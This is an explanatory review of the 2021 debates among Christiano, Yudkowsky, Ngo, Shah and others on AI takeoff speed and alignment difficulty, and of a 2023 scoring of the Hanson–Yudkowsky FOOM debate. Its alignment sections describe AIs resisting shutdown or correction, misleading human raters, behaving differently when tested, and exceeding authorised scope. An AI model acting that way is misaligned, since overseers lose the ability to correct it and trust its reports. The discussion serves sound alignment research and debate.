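Christiano claimed that whatever the world-ending system could do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, though he had no strong view about how much of its technology they would contain. Cotra explained his disagreement with Yudkowsky using the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which Yudkowsky kept mentioning because it flew and earlier machines did not. She pointed out that it was a poor aeroplane and that aircraft needed decades of investment before they mattered to the travel industry. On Christiano's view, AI had already had its first flight, in something like AlexNet in 2012, and the long period of investment was under way. On Yudkowsky's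 view, the first flight was still to come, and the AI of 2021 corresponded to the trains and ships that people used before aeroplanes.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky considered human evolution his strongest case. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection added rather few genes after the two lines separated, yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbours could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded that some modest change to a mind must be able to make it far more general, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change.

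Christiano had already answered this in his essay, arguing that evolution wasn't optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness, and that traits nobody is optimizing can change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful the whole time, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it gave a reason why AI might not repeat the jump but didn't derive any particular curve from the evidence, which he had tried to do in his 2013 report.

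Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would follow if the step from chimpanzees to humans had come mostly from bigger brains. He said that would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways", in which intelligence was less dangerous by default, and it would change his views on takeoff. He didn't believe it, because elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours and large dinosaurs could have supported extra brain tissue more easily than apes. Christiano guessed that brain size did explain most of the difference. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among living humans, he estimated that a chimpanzee was about as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair, because many people with that IQ have damaged brains, not just smaller ones.

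Cotra then pointed out that elephants and dinosaurs are evidence that brains acquired better algorithms at some point between dinosaurs and people, but they don't show a major innovation between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require one there in the same way, although he expected that many genes affecting brain circuitry had changed. When Christiano and colleagues returned to this later, Cotra suggested that it should make Yudkowsky more open to AGI arriving through steadily scaling up existing methods. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers hadn't needed a new kind of material to build the first airplane. So he is on record as expecting a sudden change in what AI can do, and only more weakly as expecting a single missing ingredient.

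They had a similar disagreement about language models. Christiano thought GPT-3 often didn't really understand what was going on, and he expected this problem to disappear in larger models, perhaps trained with a different objective. Yudkowsky also expected it to disappear before the end of the world, but only after a big architectural innovation. They tried to agree on what "big" meant by sorting examples. Christiano pointed out that, by Yudkowsky's labels, big innovations were already arriving more than once a year, and most brought only small gains. Neither found a definition that would make the prediction easy to score.

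In an early November discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that investors could overlook the research that leads to AGI. Humans became faster than cheetahs only very late, when their intelligence let them build vehicles, so anyone investing in speed would have kept backing cheetahs. Similarly, money might go to profitable factory robots while a small group worked on the system that would lead to AGI.

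Christiano replied that AI would attract investment well before it worked well as a robot, because it could take over some of the work of designing robots and, above all, of designing AI. He expected this to begin years before the drastic changes. Evolution has no parallel to this, since early humans did not help natural selection design better animals. Yudkowsky said that an AI replacing people at designing better robots sounded like the world was "about to end or has already ended". In September he had tentatively said much the same about AI doing all the research on AI. The two clearly expected different things here, and their expectations can be checked.

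### Regulation

Yudkowsky expected impressive AI alongside ordinary economic growth because he thought governments and large institutions would keep most of the benefits out of the economy. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. AI that builds houses would face the same laws that already stop people from building them. He suggested that the company that ended the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be a few years from regulatory approval.

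Christiano thought these were the wrong industries to look at. He expected the early growth to come from things like factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Yudkowsky offered the counterexample that the whole developed world rejects open borders, despite the enormous economic gains he expected from them.

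Cotra pointed out that nobody had stopped Google from using machine learning to divide work among its own chips, and that companies could presumably keep using AI behind the scenes in chip design, manufacturing and shipping. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying in the log by Christiano and colleagues that if chip manufacturing as a whole could use far more help from AI, with no other bottleneck, it would play a larger part in a FOOM than he usually envisioned.

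Christiano had thought Yudkowsky must expect very profitable AI products to appear out of nowhere. After this part of the argument, he gathered that Yudkowsky thought an AI able to end the world could appear suddenly, without anyone first making much money from something similar. This makes Yudkowsky's view more coherent, but it also means that income can't be used to test it, and income was the only general measure they had found for whether an AI system was important.

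### The nuclear pile and the month

On recursive self-improvement, Christiano's summary in the essay was that AI that is mediocre at it will come before AI that is great at it. "Oh, come on," Yudkowsky wrote, and went back to the nuclear pile that he had used against Hanson. Suppose k, the average number of further splits per split, is 0.999 in one pile and 1.001 in another, and both run for 10,000 steps:

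0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

The two values of k differ by only 0.2%, but the first reaction has practically died out and the second is about 22,000 times as strong as when it started. A precursor can therefore be nearly identical to the final system and still have almost no effect.

The calculation leaves out how long a step takes. Ten thousand steps take under three hours if each lasts one second, and twenty-seven years if each lasts one day. In AI research, a step might be a whole cycle of inventing, training and testing a new system. Crossing the threshold produces an explosion within weeks only if the steps are short or if k soon rises well above 1.

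Yudkowsky estimated that AI mediocre at self-improvement would exist about a month before AI that was great at it. He said the gap might be only an hour, and that the difference would hardly matter. He reasoned that over the past 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, people had gone from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to throw together an AI. He did not show how he got from 10,000 years to a month, and nobody in the conversation defined "mediocre" or "great".

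Christiano replied by comparing AI with the human researchers it would replace. A nuclear pile below the critical threshold dies out, but human researchers keep AI research going. He thought AI would overtake them at roughly the point where it could improve AI as fast as they could. If people had been doubling its abilities every year, the next doublings might take six months, then three, rather than ten seconds. He also argued that if some system could FOOM in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of that progress would be.

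Cotra then described what Christiano called probably the main disagreement. She first recalled that Yudkowsky had said the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, which makes the month look more like an illustration than a firm forecast. She then asked how long a given AI would take to FOOM with no human help. A weak enough system never would. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from infinity to something short as AI improved, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

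Christiano's rough guess was that the time an AI would need to FOOM would halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would come about thirteen years after one that needs two years, and the slower one would have finished long before. He expected even GPT-5 to be able to FOOM if asked, though it would take a long time. Yudkowsky named this as an underlying difference between them.

### EfficientZero

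On 3 November, Yudkowsky presented Christiano with an apparent counterexample. The Atari-playing system EfficientZero had needed only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He added that he was having trouble working out how many frames MuZero would have needed to reach the same level.

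Rohin Shah cited the paper's front page, which reported that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best system. Yudkowsky reasonably answered that scores are a poor measure of progress and that they needed to know how much more practice the older system would require to match it. Late that evening he passed on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's estimate of about four times as much.

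Christiano did not find a fourfold gain surprising. He guessed that the field had improved fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold again in successive years. Few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play, a small academic group had held the record, and simply combining that group's method with MuZero's would have beaten that record. He said he would have been surprised if DeepMind had seriously attempted the same problem in 2020 and made no progress.

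Richard Ngo objected on Yudkowsky's behalf that DeepMind considered Atari games and learning from less data to be steps towards AGI, so if it had neglected an easy gain there, this counted against Christiano's picture of well-directed effort. Christiano thought it quite plausible that DeepMind didn't find this benchmark interesting. A few hours later Beth Barnes reported that, according to a friend at DeepMind, researchers there had tried the main idea before they were concerned with data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and apparently ignored it for a while. Christiano's explanation could have turned out false, so it was more than an excuse, and the little evidence they had supported it.

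On 5 November, Holden Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn his remark once the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was "standard software improvement speed" and that it did not challenge Christiano's view at all. By late November it had also emerged that DeepMind had similar results, and Yudkowsky told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the episode had shifted the evidence somewhat in Christiano's favour.

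Yudkowsky did not think it should shift very far. He wrote that if progress is mostly smooth with an occasional leap, Christiano will win small points in most weeks and Yudkowsky will win larger ones every year or two. This follows from his view, but it means an observer has to keep score for years. He had also told Karnofsky that the decisive innovation might look like a 20% improvement on paper, if it made some missing ability work for the first time. In that case, even someone who watched benchmarks carefully could miss it.

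### What would count against Christiano

In the EfficientZero argument, Yudkowsky also asked Christiano whether his view depended on the assumption that the research leading to world-shaking AGI would be in the mainstream, and not in some "weird corner" where other methods had recently been more profitable. Christiano said it definitely depended on something like that. By mainstream he meant that more work would be going into the research than went into language models in 2021, though it did not have to be the most profitable way of doing anything yet.

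Yudkowsky then asked Christiano what would seriously challenge his view before everyone could see that transformative AI was imminent. Christiano answered "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" (Christiano and Yudkowsky). For example, he would have been "actually for real surprised" if the EfficientZero paper had supplied a crucial ingredient for robots that learn. A single case would damage his view more as the field got closer to transformative AI.

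Christiano also said that they would need to put numbers on "big" and "crowded", but they never did. Yudkowsky asked him about a hypothetical company that suddenly releases much better machine translation in 2022. Christiano said he would need to find out how many people worked on translation and how much money Google made from it before he knew how surprised to be.

He had been more concrete in September, when he listed for Christiano and colleagues things he did not expect before world economic output had doubled within a four-year period, though he allowed that they might appear early in that doubling. One was an automated researcher that could carry out the machine learning experiments of 2020 without human input. Another was an AI that was not economically valuable but could pass a competently run Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. Yudkowsky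 did not expect any AI to pass the full test before the end of the world, so an AI that passed it in an otherwise normal economy would be evidence against both their views.

Yudkowsky named less evidence that would move him toward Christiano's view. He said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would start to look a little like Christiano's world, and that a fully self-duplicating Tesla factory would settle the matter. When Christiano complained that Yudkowsky avoided almost every prediction about the time before the end, Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days".

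## 2021: Ngo, Shah and Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah mostly asked Yudkowsky why an overwhelmingly powerful AI would be a disaster, while Christiano argued with him about how much warning people would get before AI became that powerful. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky began his first conversation with Ngo, on 5 September 2021, by calling it "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo was less sure, partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work on alignment by the time it became very hard.

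### Yudkowsky's argument, step by step

Yudkowsky reasoned backwards from what humanity would need to survive. He expected only a few groups to have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, the technology would spread until somebody ran a version powerful enough to kill everyone, unless one of the early groups had used its own AGI to prevent this. He called an action that secures the world this way a *pivotal act*. His usual example, in the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, is an AGI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this and used the example to show how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. In a chat with anonymous participants that month, he called the obstacle technical, because he thought even a few well-coordinated projects would not know how to align an AGI strong enough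 to stop the next group.

An AI that can do this has to find plans that work in a complicated world. Yudkowsky called such planning *consequentialism*, by which he meant a way of solving problems rather than the view in moral philosophy that acts should be judged by their results. MIRI's index of the logs describes it as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". If R(x) is the result of doing x, and S gives each result a score, the process looks for an x that makes S(R(x)) high. It need not involve conscious thought. A cat does a little of it when it hunts, because wherever the mouse runs, the cat finds movements that end with catching it.

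Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the strength of the search, regardless of what carried it out. He asked people to imagine a mindless time machine that emits whatever output leads to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search will find it.

Nate Soares explained why such an AI would also resist correction. He compared its plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The plan has to include ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like fog in this analogy, and changing its goal is like holding up a mirror. An AI that is good at getting past obstacles will therefore tend to get past its operators too, unless someone finds a way to make it treat them differently.

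Yudkowsky wanted AIs to have *corrigibility*, his term for whatever would stop an AI from wanting to kill its makers if they had built it slightly wrong. MIRI's researchers had tried for years to describe an AI that pursues its goal well but lets people switch it off. Some of their designs gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down when things went badly, and others made it willing to bet at absurd odds that nobody would shut it down. Soares told Shah that they had hoped to show the conflict between pursuing a goal and allowing shutdown was superficial, and had failed. Their failure is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but training might still produce a design that a small group couldn't write down.

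Resistance to correction would matter much less if training reliably gave an AI the right goal. Yudkowsky argued that training rewards behaviour, and that many goals can lead to the same behaviour. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet their descendants build Moon rockets without caring much how many copies of their genes they leave. In February 2022, he added to his log with Shah a second reason training might fail to give an AI the right goal: people make systematic mistakes when they rate its work. Suppose plan A is worth 8 and people rate it 8, while plan B is worth 2 but misleads people into rating it 9. An AI whose goal is high ratings will choose B, even if it has learned exactly what the ratings taught it.

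Yudkowsky said these things happen by default, and he corrected summaries that made them sound inevitable. At his request, Shah's newsletter summary (2022) presents this as Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue", not his main one, so refuting it would not necessarily refute his whole case for pessimism.

### Science without ambitions

Ngo accepted that a large amount of this planning ability would be dangerous but doubted that useful AIs would need that much. His argument in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* started from the observation that AIs far less general than people expected had solved several of the field's grand challenges, including chess. He thought humans want power mainly because seeking it resembles things we evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Evolution did very little to make our brains good at science, so he argued that an AI as good at science as Einstein should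 be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI trained to drive red cars could also drive blue ones, whether or not its developers wanted it to, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. By analogy, he thought science and world domination had far more in common than Ngo realised. He agreed "in a certain broad sense" with the claim about Einstein, but expected Ngo to overestimate how far an AI could get in science without becoming dangerous.

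They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without having to understand mathematics as abstractly as people do. He said that if a computer-checkable proof could somehow save the world, he would switch to working on that. He thought an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

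Yudkowsky was more concerned about AI doing science than AI doing mathematics, because scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish between them. He conceded that an AI would be safer if it only analysed data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run, but he didn't know of any pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis.

Ngo suggested training AIs only on short projects, so that they would reason well for a few days and then lose track of what they were doing, much as GPT-3 did in long texts. Yudkowsky had listed a similar precaution himself, but he didn't think it would be enough. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled passages of about 4,000.

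Ngo also proposed an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this could be somewhat safer, but said that if the operators described their actual situation to it, the same AI would be planning for the real world, with no change to its internal workings. Ngo hoped that training could make it spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

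Shah later found that he had misunderstood this part of the argument, taking Yudkowsky to mean that any plan for building nanomachines is dangerous, whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky meant that reading the plan gives little protection if its author has the wrong goals, because a superintelligence could choose a plan that looks convincing and still kills everyone. Soares granted that a powerful AI that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly would mostly solve the problem, but he thought building one was the hard part.

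### Ngo's request for predictions

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. In 2008 Yudkowsky had concentrated on recursive self-improvement, and AI then advanced a long way without it. On 14 September, in the second log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky admitted that he had overlooked the possibility of such progress while he was busy with Hanson's objections. He did not think the theory had failed, because he said he had always meant it to describe what happens once an AI is capable enough, not how AI would reach human level. The 2008 posts only partly support this, because in them he also doubted that programmers could bring an AI smoothly even to average human ability.

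Ngo argued that if one surprise had made self-improvement less important than Yudkowsky expected, another could make consequentialism less important too, even if nothing was wrong with the concept. He asked what expected utility theory, the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's view, had successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome of an action by how likely that outcome is, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

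Yudkowsky supported his theory with everyday examples, such as that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo found these too easy. He wanted predictions of things people hadn't already known, because clever people have often overestimated how well a theory fits familiar facts. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but suggested that this was unrealistic. He said there were only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans, and everyone already knew how those had turned out. He thought that people who rejected his theory for lacking such predictions would rely on some other theory without saying so.

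In a later exchange, Ngo said he was trying to find out whether consequentialism was a precise concept or just a suggestive metaphor. He compared consequentialism to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he considered too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. Yudkowsky never gave him the kind of example he wanted, but did point out that Ngo had not asked the same of Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds". The lack of successful predictions is a good reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's forecast, but it doesn't make the more hopeful forecasts better supported.

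### What GPT-3 showed

Ngo counted GPT-3 as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view because it could do a variety of reasoning tasks without being very goal-directed. Yudkowsky called it "a complicated story". He thought GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that making the same design bigger would not be enough to reach AGI. He was tempted to predict that a successor might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but still be unable to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. He conceded, however, that Codex had shown these two abilities to be very close together.

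When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 October, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader who had co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky thought this view was close to Christiano's, and that Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. But he did not conclude from GPT-3 that the same design would match a human if it had 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

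Yudkowsky also denied that GPT-3 could do any science. Ngo proposed having a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He said that for a fair comparison, the person should read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and practise writing more.

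Ngo then asked about a future model that could debate an economics professor as an equal. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this with points it had read elsewhere and still be unable to do science. He did not think well-reviewed papers would settle whether it could do science either, since he had little faith in reviewers, and three MIT students had already fooled scientific journals with computer-generated nonsense. Ngo said the position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

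### Shah on what carries over from training

Shah accepted more of Yudkowsky's account of planning than Ngo did. He agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people would eventually build AIs capable of it. But he thought it quite possible that such an AI would end up with a good enough goal without much special effort. He also thought precautions like Ngo's might work up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act, and he expected some agreement not to do the riskiest things.

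Shah hoped that AI would help with alignment research before it became dangerous. An AI assistant might inspect a neural network and name what its parts respond to, rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky had many similar ideas and guessed that testing sixty might yield three that worked. He expected these methods to give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to change its plans. Shah replied that developers could train the AI on the bad cases they found.

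On 6 November they worked through an example in which developers build a larger version of MuZero and train it on video games, text and robot tasks. The developers then teach it to answer emails and social media posts, using ratings from people it isn't yet clever enough to fool. Yudkowsky agreed that lessons learned in such safe settings might carry over to dangerous ones, but he was worried about which lessons would. "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail," he told Shah. He meant that the AI would still be good at finding plans that work, but would no longer accept correction.

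Soares expected this difference because nearly every task in training rewards good planning, which follows simple patterns. He thought human values have no simple boundary, and that most tasks can be done without sharing them. Shah answered that internet text contains a lot of human values, and that people's ratings are not so far from what they value. An AGI would presumably already understand human concepts, so training might connect its goals to the right ones. He wouldn't predict this of GPT-3, which lacked the relevant concepts. He saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure when the AI moved to dangerous tasks, and he couldn't see why Yudkowsky was so sure of failure.

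A week later Shah said the explanations he was getting were circular. He kept asking why an AI would have a bad goal, and kept hearing what a capable AI with a bad goal would do. More than three months later, Yudkowsky answered him with the comparison with evolution and the point about mistaken ratings. Both are reasons to expect some difference between what people want and what an AI learns, but they don't show how large it would be. Shah had already agreed that an AI wouldn't learn the raters' judgment exactly, but he thought the errors might be too small to matter.

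Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect copy of the raters' judgment would be fatal, because it would include their mistakes. Shah had suggested having AI help the raters. For example, two copies of a model could debate a question while a person judged which had the better answer. Yudkowsky did not believe that a text-only model trained this way would learn to design advanced technology before a different kind of AI ended the world. Shah thought it eventually would, but agreed that his simple version was unlikely to be competitive.

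Shah also gave up one of his arguments. He had cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a reason to doubt that corrigibility conflicts with good planning. In this approach, an AI starts out unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour, and while unsure it would ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI would stop listening once it was confident, which is fine only if it is right about what people want. Shah agreed that it would not let people shut it down, and said he had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense. Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo agreed with him that a good planner could in principle have the goal of learning what people want.

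Shah could usually agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he did not see why leaving one unsolved would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets, which strain their materials so much that design mistakes tend to cause explosions and hardly ever an unexpectedly smooth flight. Engineers can learn from the first few explosions, but he thought nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence. Shah suspected that their underlying disagreement was about how much people could learn from AIs they could still control. Yudkowsky said that early failures mainly teach people that a problem is harder than they had hoped.

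Ngo wrote in a closing comment that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of the shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate.

### Which claims weaker systems can test

| Claim | Who made it | Systems that can test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do strong scientific work without long-range goals of its own | Ngo | Weaker than AGI |
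| Rewarding obedience gives an AI a fairly strong tendency to obey | Ngo, hedged | Weaker than AGI |
| Bigger models of GPT-3's design will not learn to do real science | Yudkowsky, hedged | Weaker than AGI |
| Training on ratings teaches an AI something other than what the raters meant | Yudkowsky; Shah in part | Weaker than AGI |
| An AI capable of a pivotal act will resist correction by default | Yudkowsky | AGI or beyond |
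| Planning ability will carry over to dangerous tasks, and corrigibility will not | Yudkowsky | AGI or beyond |
| A highly capable AI may well acquire a good enough goal without much effort | Shah | AGI or beyond |

Yudkowsky allowed an exception to his view of GPT-3's design. He said that relatively small changes to the architecture might let a system learn real science, even if its makers still called it GPT-5, and that it would then be dangerous in the way he feared. A later model that does original research is therefore evidence against his view only if its design is close enough to GPT-3's, and he never said how close. On ratings, he hoped for a concrete example from the research group Redwood, which was training a model to recognise violence in GPT-3's writing. He wanted to see what the model had learned in place of "nonviolence", but he didn't say what result would change his mind.

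Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models recognise when they are being tested and that some exceed the scope their users have authorised. In ordinary use, models mostly follow instructions well, which Ngo came closest to predicting. He expected developers to produce a very large amount of data that rewards following instructions, and he guessed that this could make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in humans. The models' ordinary behaviour is therefore modest evidence for his view. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who expected corrigibility to fail when an AI moved from safe tasks to dangerous ones.

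Models that exceed their authorised scope fit Yudkowsky's example of a person who gets around a regulation to make money. But he offered this as common sense about people and never said how capable an AI would need to be to do the same. Ngo's prediction is also consistent with some disobedience, since he noted that people often act against their survival instinct.

Yudkowsky did describe an AI that would recognise tests, making good predictions when it expected someone to check them and very different ones when it thought nobody would. He didn't say that models would recognise tests before they were dangerous, so the record leaves open whether he expected this. The finding is a bigger problem for Shah, who expected people to learn a good deal from AIs they could still control, because a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere if it can tell the two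 apart.

Yudkowsky named one test for systems that nobody had built yet. He did not think people could get an AI to make two strawberries that were identical at the cellular level, though not the molecular level, and put them on a plate without the world ending. Ngo thought this was a reasonable bar. An AI that passed the test safely would contradict Yudkowsky, but any AI able to pass would be powerful enough to kill everyone if he was right.

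Shah tried to find a bet that could be settled sooner. Yudkowsky had said that optimists usually become pessimists when they are proved wrong, so Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was a superintelligence killing everyone.

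## 2023: scoring the 2008 predictions

By 2023, deep learning had produced evidence on several of the narrower questions that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. A LessWrong user called 1a3orn went back to the book to see who had done better, and wrote *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the fullest scoring of the debate, which puts Hanson slightly ahead. The post came 97th in the forum's retrospective vote on that year's posts, according to the *voting results for the 2023 review*. The comments under it contain good arguments for reversing some of its verdicts.

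### The method

1a3orn tried to limit selective quotation by using a single document, the 2013 book, and by comparing Hanson and Yudkowsky only with each other. The post covers predictions for which strong evidence had arrived by 2023, most of which the book affirms more than once. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether the evidence would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

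If forecasts come with probabilities, anyone can calculate this surprise. Suppose Hanson had put the chance of AI arriving before brain emulation at 45% and Yudkowsky had put it at 80%. If AI arrives first, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by 80/45, or about 1.8 to 1. Suppose also that Hanson had given an 80% chance that one AI project's improvements would spread to others, and Yudkowsky 10%. If the improvements spread, the evidence favours Hanson by 8 to 1. If both things happen, the evidence favours Hanson by about 4.5 to 1 overall, because Yudkowsky was more confident when he was wrong. These percentages are invented. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave hardly any probabilities, so 1a3orn had to judge the surprise intuitively.

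1a3orn admitted skimming passages that seemed to contain no predictions, such as those on the origin of life and on the morality of taking over the world, and thought the most likely serious mistake was missing a statement. 1a3orn's post omits at least one important prediction. In his 2008 post on Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, Hanson expected AIs that could read and use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could do the same with ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing and never needed Cyc, so this is one of the clearest failed predictions in the book.

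### The verdicts

| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky, clearly | The best AI systems did far more than Cyc without using its contents |
| AI or brain emulation first? | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI was well on its way and emulation seemed as distant as in 2008, but both men had been very unsure of dates |
| Can AIs exchange learned content? | Hanson | Designs had converged, and engineers often reused parts of one network in another |
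| Do one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | A better design for language models would also help with speech and images |
| Algorithms or computing power? | Hanson | From 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, and most progress depended on it |
| How much inherited human knowledge? | Unclear, with a slight lean to Hanson if language models lead to general AI | GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large share of everything people had written |
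| Few large insights or many small ones? | Hanson on one reading, Yudkowsky on another | OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3 |

1a3orn's evidence on human knowledge includes the claim that neither DeepMind's StarCraft II player nor OpenAI's Dota 2 player could train without a head start from human games. This is true of the StarCraft system, but OpenAI's Dota system began with random settings and learned by playing against itself, although its designers chose what to reward along the way. Without the Dota example, the case for Hanson on this question depends mostly on language models.

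A commenter with the Twitter handle Algon_33 thought the post was too kind to Hanson here. Algon took Hanson's admiration for Cyc to mean that he expected intelligence to need a lot of custom engineering for different skills, which is far from training one simple network to predict text. 1a3orn agreed that this could easily be another point for Yudkowsky, but found the question too loosely defined to decide.

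1a3orn read the dispute over insights as being about the work AI would need before it reached human level. Progress up to 2023 looked to 1a3orn like the gradual improvement of aeroplanes or guns. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights were missing, or perhaps one or two (pages 445 and 450 of the book). If "few insights" means that the finished system will have a simple design, 1a3orn would give Yudkowsky the point. But the book doesn't clearly claim this, and a system that needs few insights may not be simple, since a rocket can depend on a few physical principles and still be complicated.

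### Can networks share what they learn?

The verdict on exchanging learned content drew the sharpest objections. One of 1a3orn's examples was merging two image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. If a weight is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged network, which often keeps some of what each had learned.

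A commenter who was "very surprised" by the verdict replied that this works only for image generators. The commenter thought two language models could exchange only text. Another commenter, cfoster0, cited experiments in which researchers had successfully averaged the weights of language models and of other image models, but agreed that the networks must share a starting point and the early part of their training.

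That restriction is serious because two networks with the same design but separate training may use the same weight for different things, such as recognising cats in one and dogs in the other, and averaging the weights then damages both networks. Yudkowsky predicted roughly this in 2008 with his example of two AIs that each form their own concept of an apple.

Engineers can also join two finished networks by training a small connecting piece, as DeepMind did when it linked a language model to a vision model in its Flamingo system. Commenters cited a later experiment in which a linear map, about the simplest connection possible, was enough to pass images to a language model. So the concepts of separate networks are less foreign to one another than Yudkowsky suggested. In Yudkowsky's favor, a commenter pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away. The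 commenter thought Yudkowsky's view would suggest this and found it "very surprising on Robin's model".

Since 2023, the best evidence has come from distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In the comments, cfoster0 mentioned that hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a larger scale in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes training six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error.

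This answers another comment on the 2023 post, which said that if one language model discovered a better way to reason, the discovery was unlikely to help another model think better. It does not show that models can read each other's internal concepts, because R1 passed on its skill by writing out solutions. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to the truth about the mechanism than 1a3orn allowed. But he raised the subject to argue that one AI's gains would stay with it, and it makes no difference to that argument whether a rival copies them through weights or through text, so Hanson still deserves the point, though by a smaller margin.

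### Common designs and trade secrets

Yudkowsky predicted that improvements would "definitely stay put" in a world where AI projects had incompatible designs. 1a3orn called him "pretty clearly wrong" without giving much weight to this condition, which, strictly speaking, was never met. Yudkowsky's mistake was to treat the variety of designs in 2008 as a good guide to the future. The question about exchanging content depends largely on the same mistake, so scoring both questions counts it twice.

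The designs have continued to converge, at least where outsiders can see them. Nearly all the leading models with published weights in 2025 were transformers, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and most used the same variation, in which only part of the network works on each word. Moonshot AI (2025) wrote in *Kimi K2* that its model's design was similar to that of a competitor's model, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were of the same general type. This seems to be what Hanson had in mind when he predicted that commercial developers would settle on a few standard designs.

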